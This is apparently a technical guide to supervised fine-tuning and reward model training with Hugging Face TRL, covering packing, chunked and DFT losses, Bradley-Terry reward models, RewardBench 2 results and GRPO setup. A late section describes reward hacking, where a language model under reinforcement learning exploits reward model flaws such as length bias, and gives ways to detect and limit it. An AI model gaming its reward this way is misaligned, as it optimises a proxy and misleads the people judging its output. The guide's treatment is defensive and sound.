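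Most comparisons in fine-tuning find that packing causes little or no loss of quality. In the newest, *Thousand-GPU Large-Scale Training and Optimization Recipe for AI-Native Cloud Embodied Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), training the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with packing and FlashAttention raised throughput by a factor of 1.88, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found mixed effects across seven reasoning and coding benchmarks, with no overall harm. Hugging Face had earlier reported that packing hurt its reasoning models. The OpenThoughts team suspects that the cause was cutting long examples into parts, whereas the packing code in its own test combined only short examples.

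It is less clear whether packed examples must be kept apart. *GenCLS++* (2025) compared packing with and without an attention mask between examples on several classification datasets. The mask raised the score from 46.99 to 51.19 in one setting but lowered it from 91.55 to 76.75 in another, on a different dataset. The researchers had suspected that unrelated neighbours might act like worked examples in a prompt. Separation is still the safer choice for a general assistant, since real conversations don't start with text from an unrelated one.

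Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations. Greedy packing, which avoids splitting conversations, beat padding in all eight pairings of model and dataset, raising the average score over six benchmarks by 0.75 to 4.42 points. On the largest dataset, it cut the 70B model's training time from 51 hours to under eight. But the packed runs also had far more examples per step at the same learning rate, so the larger batches may explain some of the improvement in scores.

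They also found one case where packing hurt performance. After packed training on 200,000 single-turn conversations, the 8B model did much worse on MATH, a test whose prompts include worked examples. They argue that packing had created fake multi-turn conversations, which taught the model to ignore earlier text. Making 2.5% to 5% of the data multi-turn restored the score, and a second single-turn dataset showed no such drop. If they are right, TRL's default should largely avoid the problem because it keeps examples separate.

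### Why the default loss saves memory

With long rows, the loss calculation can run out of memory before the model does. The final layer computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For 32,768 positions and a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, that is nearly 5 billion logits, or about 10 GB at two bytes each.

TRL's default, `loss_type="chunked_nll"`, saves memory by computing the logits for 256 positions at a time. It adds up each chunk's losses, discards the logits, and recomputes them when it needs the gradients. The total loss is mathematically the same, because it is a sum over positions and each position's loss depends only on its own logits. The trainer also skips positions labelled −100, so it computes no logits for a masked prompt. Hugging Face reports about 30% less peak memory in typical runs and up to 50% less for models with large vocabularies,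 at roughly the same speed.

Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens*, a guide for the later version 1.13.0, gives a larger example. With Qwen3-4B on one 80 GB GPU, this change alone raised the longest sequence that fitted from 32,000 tokens to 160,000. Also moving stored activations to main memory raised it to 256,000.

A sequence can fit in memory and still be too long for the model to use. Qwen3-4B was built for 40,960 positions, and on the 160,000-token sequence its loss began to climb after about 70,000 tokens. By the end, its predictions were worse than ones based only on how common each token is. Rescaling the position numbers with YaRN lowered the average loss over the last 20,000 tokens from 7.3 to 2.8. According to the guide, a starting loss of about 4.3 is normal for long-context runs, while one near 10 suggests a configuration error.

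The chunked loss doesn't work with Liger Kernel, a separate set of memory-saving routines, and SFTTrainer switches to the ordinary loss when a user turns Liger on. Hugging Face's memory guide also lists LoRA-style adapters and vision-language models as incompatible, but the SFTTrainer documentation for version 1.12.0 mentions only Liger. Peak memory in a short trial run will show whether the chunked loss saves memory in a given setup.

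### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Setting `loss_type="dft"` does change the mathematics. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token:

L_DFT = −Σ sg(p_t) log p_t

Here p_t is the probability of the correct token at position t, and sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the optimizer treats the multiplier as a constant. For the three answer tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the losses of 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105 become 0.347, 0.179 and 0.095. The total falls from 1.02 to 0.62, and the least likely token's loss shrinks by the largest proportion. The effect is much stronger for a token with a probability of 0.01, whose loss drops from 4.61 to 0.046.

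The stop-gradient is essential because, without it, the optimizer would reduce −p log p by making a token less likely whenever its probability p is below about 0.37.

DFT comes from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrote SFT as reinforcement learning in which the model samples an answer and earns a reward only if the answer exactly matches the example. For the two gradients to agree, each reward must be divided by the probability of the answer, so unlikely answers have an outsized influence. DFT multiplies by the probability to cancel this division. The argument is an interpretation of SFT, which never samples answers, so the case for DFT depends mainly on experiments.

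DFT's results were strong in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.92 to 18.01 with SFT and to 31.58 with DFT, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.00 to 6.33 with SFT and to 11.02 with DFT. On programming tasks in eight languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 57.62 after SFT and 62.30 after DFT. The mathematics tests sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unsharpened. DFT pushes many token probabilities towards the extremes, so part of its advantage in mathematics may come from fewer stray tokens rather than better reasoning.

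DFT did worse than SFT when the model had to learn facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A fact the model doesn't know has a low probability, so DFT gives it little weight. DFT may also work poorly for teaching a base model a new chat template, because the template's end-of-turn token may start out very unlikely.

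Later results for DFT are also mixed. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proved that DFT's objective approximates the reinforcement learning objective more closely than SFT's does, and proposed a variant that adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In controlled synthetic tests, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT could beat SFT when there was too little data for its difficulty, but had trouble fitting highly complex data. *PriFT* (2026) describes several other ways to weight tokens, some of which use the model's uncertainty as well as the token's probability. Of these methods, `SFTConfig` offers only DFT. DFT is worth trying for mathematics or code that the model can already partly handle, with ordinary SFT as the comparison.

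### Learning rate, LoRA and epochs

SFTTrainer's default learning rate for training all of a model's weights is 2e-5, falling linearly to zero. Published runs used similar rates, with Wang and colleagues at 1e-5, the LLM-jp-4 team at 4e-5, and Wu and colleagues at 5e-5 for most models.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W, so the optimizer needs far less memory. TRL users turn LoRA on by passing `peft_config=LoraConfig()` to the trainer. Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of about 1e-4, which users must set themselves because the default stays at 2e-5.

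The default precision of the weights also affects memory use. When a user passes the model's name as a string, TRL loads the weights in 32-bit precision unless `model_init_kwargs` specifies another type.

SFTTrainer trains for three epochs, or passes through the data, by default. The LLM-jp-4 team used two and the SmolLM3 team used four. More passes increase the risk of memorising a small dataset, and users can only detect this by testing on held-out examples. SFTTrainer doesn't evaluate by default, so users need to supply an `eval_dataset` and set `eval_strategy`.

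If memory limits the batch size, `gradient_accumulation_steps` adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. The loss should then be averaged over all their tokens. Suppose one small batch has 100 answer tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, and another has 900 with a mean of 0.5. Averaging the two means gives 0.75 instead of the true per-token mean of 0.55, because each token in the smaller batch counts nine times as much as one in the larger. To avoid this error, the trainer passes the loss function the item count for the whole accumulated batch. A custom loss function should divide by that count too.

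### What the training log can show

SFTTrainer logs the loss, gradient norm, token accuracy and entropy. If the loss and gradient norm jump together, the learning rate is often too high or a batch contains bad data. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting. Plotting the loss against `num_tokens` is better than plotting it against steps when comparing packed and unpacked runs, because a packed step covers more text.

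Token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's most probable token is the correct one. It can make a model look better than it is. In the three-token example, accuracy could be 100% even though the chance of sampling the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. The trainer also computes these figures with the correct earlier tokens as context, so they don't show how the model recovers from its own mistakes.

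Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A fall means the model is becoming more certain, whether or not it is right. Hugging Face fixed a bug in the SFT entropy calculation in TRL 1.3, so values from older versions may not be comparable.

None of these metrics measures whether the model follows instructions. In Hugging Face's SFT example, a Qwen3 0.6B base model trained on the Capybara dataset is asked to name the capital of France in one word. It replies, "The capital of France is Paris." The answer is correct and stops where it should, but it ignores the one-word limit. A low loss on Capybara wouldn't reveal this if most of the dataset's answers to such questions are full sentences. Reading each checkpoint's answers to a few dozen held-out prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a format, would catch it.

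## Training and testing a reward model

A few lines of code can check a word limit but not whether an explanation is clear. RewardTrainer can use preference pairs to train a model that scores qualities like clarity.

### Preparing preference pairs

Each example needs a chosen and a rejected answer. The prompt can appear at the start of both or have its own column, and either version can use plain text or messages:

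| | Prompt included in both answers | Separate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | `{"chosen": "Half of 8,000 is 4,000.", "rejected": "Half of 8,000 is 16,000."}` | `{"prompt": "Half of 8,000 is", "chosen": " 4,000.", "rejected": " 16,000."}` |
| Messages | `{"chosen": [{"role": "user", "content": "What is half of 8,000?"}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "4,000."}], "rejected": [{"role": "user", "content": "What is half of 8,000?"}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "16,000."}]}` | `{"prompt": [{"role": "user", "content": "What is half of 8,000?"}], "chosen": [{"role": "assistant", "content": "4,000."}], "rejected": [{"role": "assistant", "content": "16,000."}]}` |

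The trainer applies the chat template to messages and joins a separate prompt to each answer, so every format becomes two complete texts. In April 2025, Hugging Face still required the prompt inside both answers. The `extract_prompt` function, described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* for version 1.12.0, converts that older format by moving the longest shared opening into its own column. With plain text, the extracted prompt can include words that both answers happen to start with.

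RewardTrainer has no label for a tie. In Hugging Face's example, the first step in converting a dataset of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers is to remove the ties. Without that step, every tie would silently count as a win for the second answer, because the next step marks the second answer as chosen whenever the first didn't win. To keep ties, a team could include each one twice, once in each order, because the average loss over the two copies is lowest when the two answers' scores are equal.

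SFTTrainer truncates long examples, but RewardTrainer drops the whole pair if either text exceeds `max_length`, which was 1,024 tokens by default in April 2026, just after version 1.0. Truncating could remove the mistake that made one answer worse, but dropping pairs leaves the reward model untrained on long answers, which the language model may later produce. Comparing `len(trainer.train_dataset)` with the size of the original dataset shows how many pairs were dropped.

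### Giving a language model a single output

At each position, a language model produces a vector of numbers called a hidden state, which the output layer turns into logits. In Qwen3 0.6B, this vector has 1,024 entries. A reward model built on Qwen3 0.6B replaces the output layer with a single row of 1,024 weights, called the score head. The reward is the dot product of this row and the hidden state at the last non-padding token, the only such token from which the model can attend to the whole answer.

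When the user passes a model's name, TRL builds the head automatically by loading the model as a classifier with `num_labels=1`. Users who load the model themselves should set this value. In the forum thread *Training RewardTrainer*, a user noticed that an older documentation example left GPT-2 at its default of two outputs.

The new head starts with random weights. Without further instructions, LoRA would freeze it along with the model's original weights. It would also leave the head out of the saved adapter, and reloading the adapter could then pair it with a different random head. The fix is to name the head in the configuration:

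```python
peft_config = LoraConfig(modules_to_save=["score"])
```

### Deriving the loss

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each answer a positive strength, e^r, where r is its score. The probability that the chosen answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻ is its share of the total strength:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = e^(r⁺) / (e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻)) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The middle step divides the top and bottom by e^(r⁺), and σ is the sigmoid function. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average of

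L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the reward gap is 0.8, the preference probability is 0.690 and the loss is 0.371. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.171. An untrained head's scores don't yet distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, so the loss should start near log 2, or 0.693.

Each gradient step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻), which is 0.310 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.690 for the reversed one. This magnitude never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

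### Adding a margin for clear preferences

The basic loss treats a slight preference and an obvious one alike. Meta's Llama 2 team, whose annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, subtracted a margin m from the reward gap:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

Hugging Face gives the values from the paper's "Margin Small" setting. The last column applies them to the pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

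| Annotator's label | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.798 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.629 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.487 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.371 |

With a margin of 1, the reward gap must reach 1.8 to bring the loss down to 0.371.

The trainer uses a margin in the loss if the dataset has a column called `margin` and otherwise leaves it out. `RewardConfig` has no setting to control this. A misspelled column name therefore turns the margin off, and an unrelated column that happens to be called `margin` changes the loss.

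The scale of the margins also matters. Older TRL documentation suggested using the difference between the two answers' annotation scores as the margin. If annotators gave the answers 8.5 and 6 out of 10, the margin would be 2.5 and the loss on the example pair would be 1.87, five times the loss without a margin. Dividing each difference by the largest one in the dataset keeps the margins between 0 and 1.

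It is reasonable to start without the margin term, because its benefit is small. In Meta's tests for Llama 2, the small margins raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy by about half a percentage point, and by a little over one point on pairs labelled "significantly better". Meta removed the term for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the preference data grew.

The training log also has a "margin" entry, but this is the average reward gap, r⁺ − r⁻. For the example pair, it would be 0.8 in every row of the table.

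### Centring the scores

Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.371, so the data doesn't determine where zero should be. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same answer very different scores.

Setting `center_rewards_coefficient`, which is off by default, adds the penalty η(r⁺ + r⁻)² from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), where η is the coefficient. At the recommended η of 0.01, the penalty is 0.026 for the original scores and 1.35 for the shifted ones. It pushes both scores in the same direction by the same amount, so it moves their average towards zero without directly changing the gap between them.

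Centring doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. If both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are poor, the penalty still pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

In the forum thread *Reward Model reward value range*, a user asked how to interpret scores of 0.22 and −1.24. If they belong to two answers to the same prompt, the gap of 1.46 implies an 81% chance that people would prefer the first. The reply recommended centring the model, then dividing all scores by a constant. The constant is fitted on held-out pairs so that the predicted percentages match how often people chose each answer, and dividing by it doesn't change the ranking.

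### Learning rate and epochs

RewardTrainer's default learning rate was 1e-4 in April 2026, twice its value a year earlier and five times SFTTrainer's default. For LoRA, Hugging Face suggests about 1e-3, ten times the rate it suggests for SFT. The configuration in the forum reply uses only 5e-7. Because these rates differ so much, a team should compare several rates on held-out pairs.

The default of three epochs also goes against the common practice of training reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) provides some evidence for trying two epochs, but not three. It picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of those 18 models had trained for two epochs.

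### Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs

The basic test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. RewardTrainer logs accuracy, but like SFTTrainer, it doesn't run evaluation by default. All pairs from one prompt should go into the same split, because they often reuse the same answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling such pairs into one dataset made their reward model overfit within a single epoch.

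A small test set can't distinguish models with similar accuracy. With 500 pairs and 72% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

Label noise limits the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but the accuracy limit could be higher. If every pair has a truly better answer and each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time, two annotators agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a perfect reward model matches 84% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models reached about 72% accuracy on contractors whose labels they had trained on and 70% on others.

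Noise also limits how large the reward gap should be. If 16% of labels are wrong at random, expected loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. A logged gap that keeps growing well past this, while held-out accuracy stays flat, suggests that the model is memorising labels.

### Comparing models on RewardBench 2

Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, so a public benchmark is a useful second test. The first widely used one, RewardBench, became less informative as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

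RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. In five areas, the model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers.

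These are some of the scores Malik and colleagues reported. A language-model judge writes its verdict as text instead of using a score head.

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Score head | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
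| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 70B | Score head | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Score head | 73.1 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* tested judges on it. That study left out Ties, so its averages aren't comparable with these. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a successor for images and text, reported scores of 66% to 75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with over 90% for humans.

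RewardBench 2 scores predict practical value better for some uses than for others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

The result was different for reinforcement learning, where the team ran PPO on the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with 17 of the reward models. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought PPO to about the DPO level. But some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different line of models than the model being trained. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying a top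 model's recipe rather than downloading the model. For a TRL user, that means starting the reward model from the same SFT model that reinforcement learning will train.

### Length bias and reward hacking

A reward model can score well by learning a shortcut. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer is right 60% of the time without judging quality. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that reinforcement learning still produced most of the measured improvement over SFT when the reward model was replaced with a reward for length alone.

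A simple check for length bias is to compute held-out accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. If it is far below the overall accuracy, the model depends on length. RM-Bench, a benchmark surveyed in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), tests more broadly whether style affects a reward model's scores. Balancing the training data so that the chosen answer is longer in about half the pairs removes the simplest shortcut, but others may remain, such as headings or a confident tone.

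Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for answers that score highly, including answers unlike any in the training pairs. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, both models' scores rose at first. Later the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the large model's score followed

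R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the answers have drifted, and α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the penalty strength). True quality peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. Larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, since the others may not overrate an answer that one overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because models trained on the same preferences often share the same errors. Collecting new preference pairs on the language model's latest answers targets the reward model errors it is currently exploiting, but requires more labelling after each round.

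### Is pairwise training still a good choice?

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because they weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently in each comparison. The three score differences (A − B, B − C and C − A) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* avoids the problem with a model that takes both answers as input together, and Hugging Face lists an experimental TRL trainer for the method. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such cycles occur.

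The PPO results are a more practical criticism. If reward models with benchmark scores nearly 19 points apart lead to similar language models, pairwise accuracy doesn't measure something important, which may partly be the spread of the scores. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that a reward model's usefulness also depends on how much its scores vary across the language model's own answers. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the answers nearly the same score, which gives reinforcement learning only a weak signal. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages large gaps on the training pairs, but it can't guarantee them on new answers.

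*Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper behind Skywork-Reward-V2, provides the best recent evidence for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. People verified some preference labels, and language models used these as guidance to curate many more. The team then trained Bradley-Terry models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs. These models led seven benchmarks and outperformed recent generative reward models, which write out a judgement. The two Skywork models in the RewardBench 2 table are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, yet the newer one scores 11 points higher. Better data is the likely reason, so a team with a weak reward model should probably improve its preference pairs before changing the loss.

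A score head is hardest to justify in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the best Skywork model, probably because a judge can work through a problem before evaluating the answers. The judges in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better in other areas too. But a small model with a score head needs only one pass over each answer, which matters when many thousands of answers have to be scored during reinforcement learning.

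### Using the reward model in GRPOTrainer

GRPOTrainer accepts a reward model's name or folder directly in `reward_funcs`. It loads the model with one output and finds the matching tokenizer, so the reward model and the language model can use different ones. The list can also include ordinary Python functions, such as a check that each answer stays within 100 words:

```python
def within_limit(completions, **kwargs):
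    return [float(len(c[0]["content"].split()) <= 100)
            for c in completions]

trainer = GRPOTrainer(
    model="my-sft-model",
    reward_funcs=["my-reward-model", within_limit],
    args=GRPOConfig(
        reward_weights=[1.0, 2.0],
        beta=0.05,
        max_completion_length=512,
        log_completions=True,
    ),
    train_dataset=prompts,
)
```

The trainer takes a weighted sum of the rewards, so their scales matter. If the reward model's scores for a group of answers range from −2 to 3, an answer can break the word limit, lose the 2 points and still come first. Centring isn't necessary here because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes any constant offset.

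`beta` controls the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Hugging Face's June 2026 documentation, it defaults to 0, which turns the penalty off. That may be acceptable when a program checks the answers, but a learned reward model is easier to exploit. Malik and colleagues used the 0.05 above for PPO, and it is only a starting point for GRPO. With `log_completions=True`, the trainer records sample answers. If the reward keeps rising while the answers become longer or more repetitive, the language model is probably exploiting the reward model, and an earlier checkpoint may be better.
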